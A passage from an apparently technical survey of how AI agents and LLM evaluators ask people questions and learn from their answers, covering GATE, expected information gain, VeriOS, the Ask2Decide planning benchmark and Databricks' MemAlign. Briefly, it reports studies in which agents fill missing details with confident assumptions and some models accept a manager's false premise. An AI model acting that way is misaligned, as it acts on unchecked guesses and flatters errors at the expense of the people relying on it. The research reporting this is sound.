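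In the Qwen2.5-32B test, a correction fitted on 25 labelled runs usually improved the calibration of the agent's estimates, and one fitted on 200 almost always did, but neither made the estimates better at separating successful runs from failed ones. An operator's answers could have the same limited effect if a system uses them only to rescale its confidence.

### When the disagreement is about values

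Ranking by ignorance puts form B, with its 10–10 split, near the end of the queue. This seems wrong if the reviewers disagree about how much personal data a company should be allowed to request. The system could decide a contested question automatically because experts had disagreed about it so much. A person may need to decide because the facts don't settle the question, or because only the user or someone at the company has the authority to accept the risk.

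Lail's ranking is about which labels to buy, but form B needs a decision from someone entitled to make it, not a 21st label. A system can therefore keep two queues, sending cases with high ignorance to any qualified reviewer and cases with high disagreement and serious consequences to the person responsible.

The second queue depends on recognising disagreement, which is difficult before anyone has labelled the case. Until then, the estimate comes entirely from the judge's prediction, and on the sentence pairs these predictions were far from how the annotators split. A developer would probably want a few labels before treating a form as contested. If the action can't wait or can't be undone, a fixed rule that sends the form to the responsible person is safer.

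The system also has to store that person's decision differently from an ordinary label. Suppose the company's privacy officer decides to block form B. Adding this decision to the 20 existing labels would only raise the estimated share for "block" from 50% to 52%, leaving the form as contested as before. If the system instead saves the decision as a rule, it will block the next such form, whatever the other reviewers would have said.

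## GATE: generating open-ended questions

When an operator chooses from a list, as in KnowNo, the choice doesn't include their reason. An open-ended question, which the operator answers in their own words, can reveal that reason. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early direct comparison of open-ended questions with other ways of finding out what people want. In its approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model writes questions for a person and then uses the answers to predict that person's decisions.

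### Five minutes of questions

Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three tasks. GPT-4 had to predict which of 16 online articles a person would want to read, in which of 28 situations they would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which of 54 strings they would accept as an email address. Participants had up to five minutes to give it information, in one of these ways:

- answering yes/no questions, such as whether they enjoy articles about health
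- judging edge cases that GPT-4 made up, such as an email address with an unusual symbol
- answering open-ended questions, such as what their hobbies are and why they enjoy them
- writing a description of their preferences without any questions
- labelling real articles (in the article task only)

After each minute, GPT-4 used the person's answers so far to estimate the probability that they would say "yes" to each test case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said "yes" and 0.2 if they said "no". Li and colleagues plotted the average score's rise above its starting value over time and took the area under the curve, which rewards methods that get useful information early.

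This score rewards overconfidence, so it doesn't measure calibration. Suppose people say "yes" to 70% of a certain kind of case. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one that always gives it 1.0 scores 0.70. The first model has the better Brier score, 0.21 compared with 0.30 (lower is better). GATE's results therefore show how well the answers helped GPT-4 predict what people would say, but not whether its probabilities became better calibrated.

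### Which questions worked

In the conference version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) emphasise open-ended questions, which did better than written descriptions on the article and email address tasks, matched them on the moral task, and also did better than labelling on the article task. In the 2023 version, they emphasised yes/no questions, which did better than written descriptions on all three tasks, although the difference on the moral task could have been due to chance. The significance tests compare each question type only with the older methods, so they don't establish that open-ended questions are better than yes/no questions.

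The email result is also weaker than it looks. Written descriptions did slightly worse than no information, partly because people misdescribed their own preferences. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted "user@domain.edu". Only the edge cases did significantly better than no information. When Li and colleagues reran the predictions with GPT-4o, open-ended questions still did best on articles but fell behind on email addresses.

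On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated answering questions as no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less. Yes/no questions and labels were among the easiest. People also overestimated how much their descriptions had covered. In the article task, their average rating for coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 after they saw the test cases. People can't easily tell what they have left out, which is probably the best argument for having a system ask at all. But these participants were describing their own tastes, and an operator judging an agent's action may find open-ended questions harder.

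### How a model writes a question

GATE produces each question with a single prompt. The prompt states what GPT-4 has to find out, for example which rules a person thinks a valid email address must follow, and includes all earlier questions and answers. It then tells GPT-4 to write the most informative question it can, on an aspect not yet covered, and to keep it short and free of jargon. GPT-4 doesn't calculate how informative the question is.

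A weaker model can get stuck on one topic. When a participant told Mixtral, an open model, that they loved post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), a group that includes all four GATE researchers, acknowledge in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* that language models struggle with important parts of learning preferences. Still, GATE's simple prompt has held up fairly well. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) tests ways of clarifying a request before turning it into an optimization problem, and GATE was competitive when users could answer freely.

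Many later methods write several candidate questions and choose the one with the highest expected information gain. As *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) explains, the gain from a question depends on the answer, which nobody knows in advance, so the method averages over the possible answers. If $h$ is what the user wants, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer, then

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(h) - \sum_a p(a \mid q)\,H(h \mid q,a)$$

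Here $H$ is entropy, as in Lail's split, but measured in bits. If a user tells an agent to sign up "with my usual address", and the work and personal addresses are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit.

- "Work or personal?" removes all of it, so the expected gain is 1 bit.
- "Shall I go ahead?" gets a "yes" in both cases, so the gain is zero.
- "Is this account for your job?" falls in between. If 80% of people who mean the work address say "yes", and 20% of the others do, either answer leaves an 80/20 split. That is 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 0.28 bits.

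If the agent were already 90% sure of the work address, even the first question could gain only 0.47 bits.

To use the formula, a system needs a list of possible readings and a guess at how a user would answer under each one. A model usually supplies both. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) describes an image search tool in which a model predicts how someone looking for each remaining image would answer. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer the user's request before and after a simulated reply, and picks the question that most reduces the spread of their answers.

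*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that if a simulated user reveals its goal in reply to any question, a model in training gets rewarded for asking generic ones. Skill at asking questions also may not carry over to new tasks. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained a model on questions chosen by their expected information gain and found no transfer to a task left out of training.

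The formula also counts only the readings on the list. If the user means a newly opened email account that isn't listed, "Work or personal?" still scores a full bit. And the formula treats all uncertainty alike, whether or not resolving it would change what the agent does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) derives expected information gain as a special case of a broader rule that weighs the consequences.

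### Three questions about one form

Suppose an evaluator has flagged a supplier's sign-up form because it requests a phone number. The operator also knows that the company's lawyers have told staff to stop using this supplier until a new contract is signed.

| Format | Question | Answer | Effect on the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | "May the agent give this site a phone number?" | "No" | The privacy score rises by a preset amount |
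| Edge case | "Would the form be fine if it asked only for an email address?" | "No" | The privacy score rises further |
| Open-ended | "What should the agent know before it submits this form?" | "Legal says not to use this supplier until the new contract is signed." | None until a model interprets the reply |

The first two answers map directly to a score, and a developer can count them. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) gives similar reasons for the popularity of closed formats in social simulations, in which language models play the part of people. But here the evaluator infers the wrong cause from those two answers. It will treat other harmless forms that ask for an email address as suspicious, and it may let the agent order from the same supplier through a page that asks for no personal data.

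Only the open-ended question reveals the contract, which AURA's standard risk dimensions don't cover. A list with an "other" option can also allow such an answer. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) classifies any list with a vague catch-all option as open-ended, so KnowNo's questions would qualify when they include option E.

A model then has to interpret the reply. The reply could mean blocking this form, every form from the supplier, or every supplier with an expired contract, and the model also has to work out when the block ends. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an interpreter adds information that wasn't in the reply. In one example, a model asks what a hidden object is made of, and another replies that it is shiny and metallic. A third model converts this into scores of 0.9 for metal, 0.7 for steel and 0.6 for aluminium, although nothing in the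 reply favours steel over aluminium.

Yes/no answers can go wrong in the same way. One GATE participant said "no" when asked whether an email address should contain a period after the @ symbol. GPT-4o predicted that they would reject "user@domain.edu", but they accepted it. The participant may have meant only that a period isn't required, though Li and colleagues treat the answer as noise.

The wording can also push the operator towards an answer. "What worries you about this site?" implies that something is wrong, and an operator with no concerns may come up with a minor one. Li and colleagues checked whether talking to GPT-4 had shifted people's later judgements and found no effect. However, their prompts didn't reveal an expected answer, whereas a question about a flagged action often reveals the evaluator's suspicion. A developer could reduce both problems by asking a neutral open-ended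 question first and then checking the interpretation with a closed one, such as "Should I block all orders from this supplier until you lift the ban?"

### Open against closed, with people and with models

No published study seems to compare open-ended and closed questions for people who review agents' actions. The nearest test with people is in *ProCompNav* (2026), in which an agent searches for a particular object after an ambiguous request. Twenty people took a median of 9.25 seconds to answer an open-ended question and 2.69 seconds to answer a yes/no question, and all 20 preferred the yes/no format. At those speeds, an open-ended question followed by a yes/no check would take about 12 seconds, more than four times as long as the yes/no question alone.

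*Choose, Don't Label* (2026) gives evidence that closed questions get more accurate answers. When a system was trying to find out which program a user wanted, people answered multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately than questions asking for the correct output for a given input. The output questions aren't really open-ended, though, because each has a definite answer that the user must work out.

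In tests between models, by contrast, open-ended questions worked better. Hutson and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B identify a hidden object within 50 turns by questioning another model. It succeeded in 39.4% of games when it could ask anything and in 32.1% when it could ask only yes/no questions. The gap may be small because only 5.9% of the questions they classified were open-ended, even though the model was free to ask them. When it had to ask open-ended questions, it succeeded in 97.4% of games. People would probably give less helpful answers than the model did. In the *ProCompNav* test, 89% of people's open-ended answers in Korean had three words or fewer, while the simulated users wrote at length.

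Open-ended questions could still save effort if one replaces several closed ones. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), two annotators compared pairs of conversations between a user and an agent. When one conversation had more questions than the other, they judged it more burdensome about 91% of the time. The number of words in the agent's questions predicted their judgement no better than chance. But the annotators were reading other people's conversations, so they didn't have to stop their own work to answer.

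### VeriOS and other agents that write their own questions

GATE's questions come before any action, but some newer agents write a question when they run into trouble. In *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained one to operate phones, tablets, computers and websites from screenshots. At each step, the agent classifies the screen as normal or as one of four kinds that call for a question: a malfunction, a sensitive action, missing information or several plausible options. If the screen is normal, it acts. Otherwise it writes a question, reads the answer, and must then act without asking again, even if the answer was unclear.

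Wu and colleagues split each training example in two, so that the agent learned when and what to ask separately from how to turn an answer into an action. A later stage of training rewarded questions that matched the ones annotators had written for the same screens. This probably makes the questions sensible, but it doesn't encourage the agent to ask about anything the annotators hadn't thought of.

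The table gives the share of correct actions for the larger version of the agent and for the best of 13 others on each kind of screen.

| Kind of screen | Best other agent | VeriOS-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Several plausible options | 23.8% | 47.6% |
| Missing information | 21.4% | 73.2% |
| Malfunction | 59.1% | 84.1% |
| Sensitive action | 81.5% | 94.1% |
| Normal | 72.0% | 70.1% |

Wu and colleagues report overall success rates of 73.8% for VeriOS-Agent and 54.0% for the next-best agent. These totals aren't comparable because the first is the plain average of the five categories, while the second gives each screen equal weight. When each screen counts equally, VeriOS-Agent gets about 70%, so its lead is about 16 percentage points instead of 20. The percentages also imply that only 14 of the 187 test screens had missing information.

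Much of VeriOS-Agent's lead may come from having human answers at all. Four of the other agents scored exactly the same on normal screens as in an earlier run without human answers, which suggests they had none in the main test either. The answers given to VeriOS-Agent were also written in advance, and some were direct instructions, such as which button to click. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to use a good answer, but not that people would understand its questions or reply as helpfully. Wu and colleagues didn't compare question formats, and the agent doesn't store answers for later tasks.

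Recognising when to ask is still difficult. Before this training, the agents that Wu and colleagues tested classified between 47% and 61% of screens correctly. The smaller VeriOS-Agent reached 80% and the larger one 75%, both before the final stage of training. Developers have started to test this skill directly. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone benchmark in which close to 40% of the items involve an exchange with the user, and an agent can fail by going ahead when it should have asked.

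In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, identify ambiguities in 30 business scenarios and human experts resolve them. The models' advice then improved, most of all in how well it respected the scenario's constraints. An automated judge, validated against human ratings, scored the advice. But when a manager's instructions rested on a false assumption, some of the models accepted it. An evaluator that treats every open-ended reply as true would copy such mistakes into its scores.

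## Ask2Decide: whether agents ask for the facts that change a decision

Even an informative answer may leave the agent's decision unchanged. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for the facts that would change it. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or assigning nurses. In each task, an operator knows current facts missing from the records, and an optimization program, called a solver, computes which of those facts change the best plan.

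### From a request to a scored plan

In one task, the agent must plan a morning's door-to-door rides with two vehicles, keeping the total distance as short as possible. Its records contain addresses, distances, time windows and vehicle capacities. The operator, real or simulated, holds several notes, each giving one fact about a single object, such as that vehicle 1 has to return to the depot by 10:00. The records may lack a fact because nobody wrote it down, something happened that morning, or somebody made a mistake.

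The agent can question the operator, run the solver and submit a plan. The operator can send at most 15 messages. The agent is told that only its first plan counts, so it has a reason to ask before planning. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

A judge scores each plan under the true conditions but never shows the agent the score. A plan that breaks a rule is infeasible and has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to 1. A route 20% longer than necessary has a loss of 0.20.

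### What a missing fact is worth

According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40. An agent that hasn't asked about the deadline must choose one plan without knowing whether 11:40 or an earlier time applies. Tang and colleagues define the value of the missing fact as the loss that even the safest plan could incur. For every possible plan, they take the loss if the fact holds and the loss if it doesn't, and keep the larger of the two. The safest plan is the one for which this larger loss is smallest. That loss is the minimax regret:

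$$\Delta_h(S) = \min_{x}\,\max\{\,\ell(x;\theta_S),\;\ell(x;\theta_{S\cup\{h\}})\,\}$$

Here $h$ is the missing fact, $S$ is the set of other hidden facts the agent already knows, $\theta_S$ is the planning problem with those facts applied, and $\ell(x;\theta)$ is the loss of plan $x$ in problem $\theta$.

The regret for vehicle 1's earlier return is 0.353. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest plan under the records is 100 km long and the shortest plan that gets vehicle 1 back by 10:00 is 135.3 km. The 100 km plan has no loss if the deadline is 11:40 but is infeasible if it is 10:00, so its larger loss is 1. The 135.3 km plan has no loss if the deadline is 10:00 and is 35.3% too long if it is 11:40, so its larger loss is 0.353. No plan can do better, because any plan that meets the 10:00 deadline is at least 135.3 km long.

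According to another note, vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. This sounds just as important, but the same plan is best whether or not the deadline is real, so its regret is zero. Tang and colleagues call a fact a twin if it has the same form as a fact that matters but concerns a different object and doesn't change the best plan.

The value of a fact also depends on what the agent already knows:

| Fact | Regret if the agent knows only the records | Regret if the agent knows all the other facts |
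|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may take longer than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

Once the agent knows everything else, getting vehicle 1 back by 10:00 adds only 0.7% to the distance, presumably because the other facts already rule out most plans that bring it back late. The ride limit makes no difference at first but becomes important later. An agent that ranked its questions only at the start would put the ride limit last and might never ask about it. It would do better to rank the questions again after each answer.

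A fact can also be bad news but not worth asking about, because it doesn't change the best decision. In a task about blending candy, the best possible profit today is \$2,800. It would be \$3,250 if glucose syrup still had the price in the records, but the best blend would be the same. No plan could have avoided the \$450 loss from the higher price, so its regret is zero. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

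### Possible facts and probable ones

Minimax regret doesn't depend on how likely a fact is. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 2% chance that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00. The 100 km plan then has an expected loss of 0.02, so asking can reduce the expected loss by at most 0.02. If the chance is 30%, the 100 km plan has an expected loss of 0.30 and the longer plan has an expected loss of 0.70 × 0.353, or about 0.25, so asking can reduce the expected loss by about 0.25. Minimax regret is 0.353 in both cases.

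*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities instead. Its agent estimates how much each possible answer would improve its decision, weights these gains by how likely the answers are, and subtracts a penalty for asking. If the penalty were 0.05 on the scale above, the agent would ask at 30% but not at 2%. In the paper's own tests, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Like expected information gain, it relies on a language model's guesses. It also works only with closed questions, because the agent has to list the possible answers in advance.

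Regret suits a benchmark because the people who build the benchmark know the hidden facts and don't have to guess how likely they are. It is also less subjective than the severity labels in *Ask Before You Optimize*, which rate each missing requirement as blocking, substantive or secondary without computing how much its absence would worsen the decision. But a solver can compute regret only if someone can write the decision as a mathematical problem, which is possible for choosing a delivery route but much harder for judging whether an email is too blunt to send.

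### Good planners, poor questioners

Tang and colleagues ran each of four models once on every task, with a simulated operator. They also gave each model all the hidden facts at the start and had it submit a single plan, to measure how well it could plan with nothing missing.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | First-plan loss | Loss with all facts given | Final-plan loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
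| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

When the four models had to ask for facts, their first plans were infeasible on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts. Most of each model's loss therefore came from not knowing the facts. The exception was DeepSeek on 17 larger tasks, which were too hard for it even with all the facts given (its loss was 0.65).

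The work is ongoing and the numbers aren't final. Tang and colleagues give the loss with all facts as 0.05–0.28 in their results but 0.03–0.26 in their closing discussion. Still, the drop is so large that small corrections wouldn't change the conclusion. Another benchmark, *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), shows the same pattern. It reports that agents solved up to 89% of complex tasks with complete information, but as few as 4% when a few critical details were missing. The agents usually filled the gaps with confident assumptions.

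The twins show whether the models asked for the facts that change a decision. The next table gives the average share of facts that each model learned before its first plan, including any that the operator volunteered.

| Model | Facts that change the plan | Twins | Facts that change the plan, 17 larger tasks | Twins, 17 larger tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 37% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 31% | 33% |
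| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 26% | 27% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | not reported | not reported |

The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the decisive facts and 32–41% of the twins. This preference for decisive facts is small and uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol has the largest gap, but its 95% intervals overlap (42–63% for decisive facts and 30–53% for twins), and Tang and colleagues don't report an interval for the difference. The preference disappeared on the larger tasks, even though GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there.

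It is harder to say how much better a good questioner could do. A twin's regret usually comes from comparing the recorded value with the true value, which the agent doesn't know until it asks. Vehicle 2's deadline of 10:40 doesn't change the decision, but a deadline of 9:30 might have. Asking about a twin can therefore be sensible, and even an ideal agent would sometimes do it. Tang and colleagues suggest building an agent that chooses its questions by regret but haven't tested one, so there is no benchmark score for good questioning to compare these gaps with.

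### Why the final plan hides poor questions

GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, and nearly all of its first plans failed. Its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after at most two revisions. The other three models' losses started between 0.60 and 0.82 and ended between 0.42 and 0.45. Judged only by their final plans, Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol would seem to have asked about equally well, though Gemini asked 3.9 questions per task and GPT-6.1 Sol asked 8.2.

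The models caught up because an agent learns from a rejection that something is different today, and often which part of the plan is wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore use the first plan to measure questioning and report the final plan separately as a measure of recovery.

If an agent asks first, the operator has to answer a question about vehicle 1, but if it submits a plan and waits for corrections, the operator has to find the mistake. A tired operator might miss it, and a correction comes too late if the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file. Evaluations that count only the final result score the two approaches the same when both end in a good plan.

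### How people answered

To find out how real operators reply, Tang and colleagues recruited 19 people, who completed 79 sessions on 22 of the smaller tasks. The planning agent was always DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The participants weren't experts in nursing rosters or bus networks, so the researchers gave them the notes, a check of each plan against the true conditions, and an optional assistant that pointed to the relevant note.

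The researchers compared these people with a default simulated operator, a language model with the same notes and a prompt explaining the rules. They then used the sessions to build a better simulated operator, CalOp. At each turn, CalOp picks a type of reply, such as rejecting a plan without a reason, at the rates observed in people. One call to a language model then selects the facts to reveal, and another writes the reply in the style of people's actual replies.

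| | People | Default simulated operator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Facts revealed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that omit the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plans that were optimal | 81.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Average final-plan loss | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

When the agent's plan was wrong, people often wrote only that it was wrong, or gave a hint. The default operator nearly always supplied the missing fact, so the agent could fix the plan without asking another question. The exact figure of 43% may have been affected by the study's rules, which told participants to answer only questions about a specific object. Some may have concluded that they shouldn't volunteer a correction, but the default operator had the same rules and still volunteered corrections.

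The agent's first plan was infeasible more often with the default operator (48.5% of runs) than with people (32.9% of sessions). Its final plan was infeasible in 6.1% of runs with the default operator and 7.6% of sessions with people. People apparently helped more before the first plan and less after it, although the difference in final plans is too small to be sure of.

CalOp sounds more like a person than the default operator does, but it isn't clear that agents get more realistic scores with it. With CalOp, agents' share of optimal final plans is further from the human figure than with the default operator, but their average loss is closer. Tang and colleagues developed several versions and chose the one whose replies were closest to people's, measured partly on replies they had used to build it, so it may match new people less well.

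The benchmark's main results may be too pessimistic. In a later run on 24 tasks with CalOp, DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible on 16. When people had earlier played the operator on 22 of those tasks, the infeasible rate was about a third. The comparison is rough because the solver and time limit had changed by the later run, and the default operator's rate had also risen, to 14 of 24. The rule about specific questions may also have contributed to the difference, since the software enforced it in the later run, while the participants had only been asked to follow it.

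### What simulated operators get wrong

Larger studies have also found that simulated users are poor substitutes for people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to an agent. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated users, who tended to be more polite, give more details at once and complain less. Describing these differences in one simulated user's prompt made some of its habits more human but made it less like people overall.

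*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated success rates were too low for some tasks and too high for others. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded with them only 39.0% of the time. Some of this difference is probably chance, because five runs give only a rough measure of a task's difficulty. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7).

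A review system tested only on simulated people may collect fewer corrections when real people use it. Suppose a system stores the reason whenever an operator rejects a plan. In 100 rejections, the default simulated operator would supply the correcting fact 93 times, but the people in the Ask2Decide study would supply it only 57 times. The system would therefore store nearly 40% fewer corrections than the test suggested. The other 43 replies would still be useful as labels that a plan was wrong, but they wouldn't identify what to change next time. The system could follow up with a question such as "Which part of the plan is wrong?", but its developer would need to test this with real operators to find out how often they answer.

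Simulated people can also distort the labels. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations that human participants had rated. Its ratings were higher than theirs for the agent's naturalness and for willingness to use it again, but slightly lower for task success. An evaluator adjusted to match such simulated ratings perfectly could still be badly calibrated against the people it is supposed to serve.

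### Broad questions and calibration

An Ask2Decide operator answers questions about a specific object, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", but not general ones like "Any other constraints?" Without this rule, an agent could collect every note with one question, and the benchmark couldn't measure whether the agent could identify what to ask about. Similarly, the simulated user in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) has instructions to push back on vague requests for more details, and *Ask Before You Optimize* gives no credit for a catch-all question.

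Ask2Decide doesn't test broad, open-ended questions like those GATE's participants answered. At work, "Is anything different today?" may be the best first question, and a dispatcher might well reply that vehicle 1 is needed back early. Ask2Decide's results do suggest how much a complete answer would help. When the operator put all the notes in the first message, DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible in only 6.3% of sessions with people and 3.0% of runs with the default operator. A real answer would probably be less complete, since people are poor at noticing what they have left out.

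The benchmark also scores only plans. No model had to say how likely its plan was to work, and none kept an operator's answers for the next task. With a small addition, the benchmark would be a good test of calibration, because the judge can determine with certainty whether each plan is feasible. Before submitting its first plan, the agent could state the probability that nothing important is missing. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans were feasible on 42% of tasks, so an average stated probability of 80% would show that it was badly overconfident. Asking again after each of the operator's answers would show whether they brought the stated probability closer to the real success rate.

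## MemAlign: turning reviewers' comments into an evaluator's memory

MemAlign, a method from the data and AI company Databricks, keeps people's answers and uses them to change an evaluator, unlike the agents in Ask2Decide. When an expert corrects an LLM judge's verdict and explains why, MemAlign stores the explanation and adds it to the judge's prompt for later cases, without changing the model itself. The method has been part of MLflow, an open-source toolkit for testing and monitoring AI systems, since version 3.9.0.

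*MemAlign*, Databricks' post introducing the method, describes a support bot answering a customer who complains about a double charge. The bot explains that one charge will reverse itself within five to seven business days. An ordinary LLM judge approves this reply because it is correct and complete, but the company's expert rejects it as too cold. The reply should have started with reassurance, a standard the judge had no access to. With Lail's formula, the expert's label would correct the estimate for this reply only. MemAlign is supposed to apply the correction to replies that nobody has reviewed.

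### From a comment to a changed verdict

In MLflow's tutorial *Agent Optimization Pipeline*, an agent answers baseball coaches' questions, and an LLM judge passes or fails each answer. The comment and guideline below come from the tutorial, which uses mock expert feedback. The two answers are illustrations.

1. The agent reports that a batter hits .316 against a certain pitcher, and the judge passes the answer.
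2. An expert changes the verdict to "fail" and comments, "Missing sample size context". The average comes from only 38 at-bats.
3. A language model turns the comment into a general guideline: "fail responses that omit sample sizes".
4. MemAlign also keeps the case itself as an example, with the expert's verdict and comment.
5. The agent later reports that another batter hits .400 against the same pitcher, again without the number of at-bats. The judge's prompt now contains the guideline and the earlier case, and the judge fails the answer.

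Databricks calls the guidelines semantic memory and the examples episodic memory. The judge gets every guideline each time, but only the examples most similar to the new case (five by default). MemAlign finds these by comparing embeddings. A bad example can mislead the judge about similar cases, while a bad guideline can affect any verdict. AURA reuses a stored score after an exact match, but MemAlign has the judge evaluate every case, even one it has seen before.

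The judge's original instructions already included citing data with sample sizes among the requirements for passing an answer. The comment in this case turned that requirement into a separate guideline.

An operator can read the guidelines because MemAlign adds them to the judge's written instructions. According to MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*, the operator can withdraw a comment by selecting the recorded cases with wrong or outdated feedback and running a command called "unalign". This produces a new judge without the knowledge that came from those cases. Databricks says users can also overwrite old records. MLflow's *Judge Alignment* lists MemAlign as the default way to adapt a judge, though the method is still labeled "experimental".

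### Databricks' own tests

Databricks compared MemAlign with three prompt optimizers (MIPROv2, SIMBA and GEPA), programs that try out different instructions for a judge and keep the ones that score best on labelled cases. The tests covered five kinds of judgement:

- whether an answer is correct (FinanceBench and HotpotQA)
- whether it is faithful to its source (HaluBench)
- whether it is safe (a private set of medical questions from the company Flo Health)
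- which of two responses is better (two parts of Auto-J)
- how well a response meets one of ten detailed criteria, such as its use of humour, on a scale from 1 to 5 (Prometheus)

Databricks ran each judge on GPT-4.1-mini, gave it up to 50 examples to learn from, and tested it on the remaining cases in each dataset. On the Prometheus criteria, MemAlign's learning step took about 40 seconds and cost about \$0.03, compared with 9 to 85 minutes and \$1–5 for the optimizers.

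On cases they had already learned from, MemAlign's judges often reached 90% accuracy or more, while the optimizers' judges often levelled off in the 70s or 80s. But a MemAlign judge may have the case and the expert's verdict in its example memory, so this largely tests retrieval. On new cases, MemAlign did better than the optimizers at judging correctness and about as well on the other four kinds of judgement. Its clearest advantages are therefore speed and lower cost. Databricks ran GEPA with a "light" search budget, and a longer search might have produced a better judge at a higher price.

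The \$0.03 covers only the learning. Searching the memory adds 0.8 to 1 second to each later verdict, and the guidelines and examples make every prompt longer. An evaluator that checks an agent's actions before they run would add this delay to every action.

Databricks compared comments with plain labels on one Prometheus criterion, the correct use of technical terms. Comments worked slightly better with five or fewer examples, but the gap narrowed as examples were added. An expert with little time could therefore explain the first few corrections and only label the rest. MLflow's *GEPA Alignment Optimizer* even recommends GEPA, not MemAlign, for complex criteria and reviewers who write detailed explanations.

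For verdicts from a fixed list, Databricks measured how often the judge matched the human label. This is raw agreement, with no correction for chance. For scores from 1 to 5, it used the concordance correlation coefficient:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,s_{xy}}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average scores from the judge and the experts, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances, and $s_{xy}$ is the covariance. The coefficient is 1 only if the two sets of scores are identical. If a judge scores every response one point higher than the experts, and both variances are 1, the ordinary correlation is still 1, but $\rho_c$ is 2/3.

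Both measure agreement, not calibration, because neither uses the judge's confidence. Databricks' user guide, *Align LLM judges with human feedback*, also promises 30% to 50% better agreement with people but cites no data. It recommends starting with at least 10 reviewed cases, preferably 50 to 100, and making at least 30% of them negative examples.

### Fifty notebooks from Genie Code

Databricks has also tried MemAlign on its coding agent, Genie Code, which writes notebooks (documents that combine code and results) for machine learning tasks. *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code* (Nosov, Martinović and colleagues) describes nine LLM judges that each grade one aspect of a notebook from 1 (bad) to 3 (good).

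Experts graded 50 notebooks by the same rubrics and gave a short reason for each grade. Nosov and colleagues split the notebooks into four groups, had the judges learn from three and tested them on the fourth, repeating this until each group had been used for testing. The table gives the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts'. The two figures marked "about" come from adding or subtracting the reported changes.

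| Aspect of the notebook | Before | With guidelines and examples | With guidelines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.680 | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Model use | 0.562 | 0.125 | about 0.27 |
| Filling in missing data | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.455 |
| Data exploration | 0.407 | about 0.54 | not reported |
| Logging of experiments | 0.062 | no significant change | 0.396 |

With both memories, the first three aspects improved significantly, by 74%, 78% and 89%. For model training, this means the total error over 50 notebooks fell from 34 points to 9. The 89% probably comes from fewer notebooks, because the rubric for missing data applies only when some data is missing. The figures would fit a drop from 9 points to 1 over 19 notebooks.

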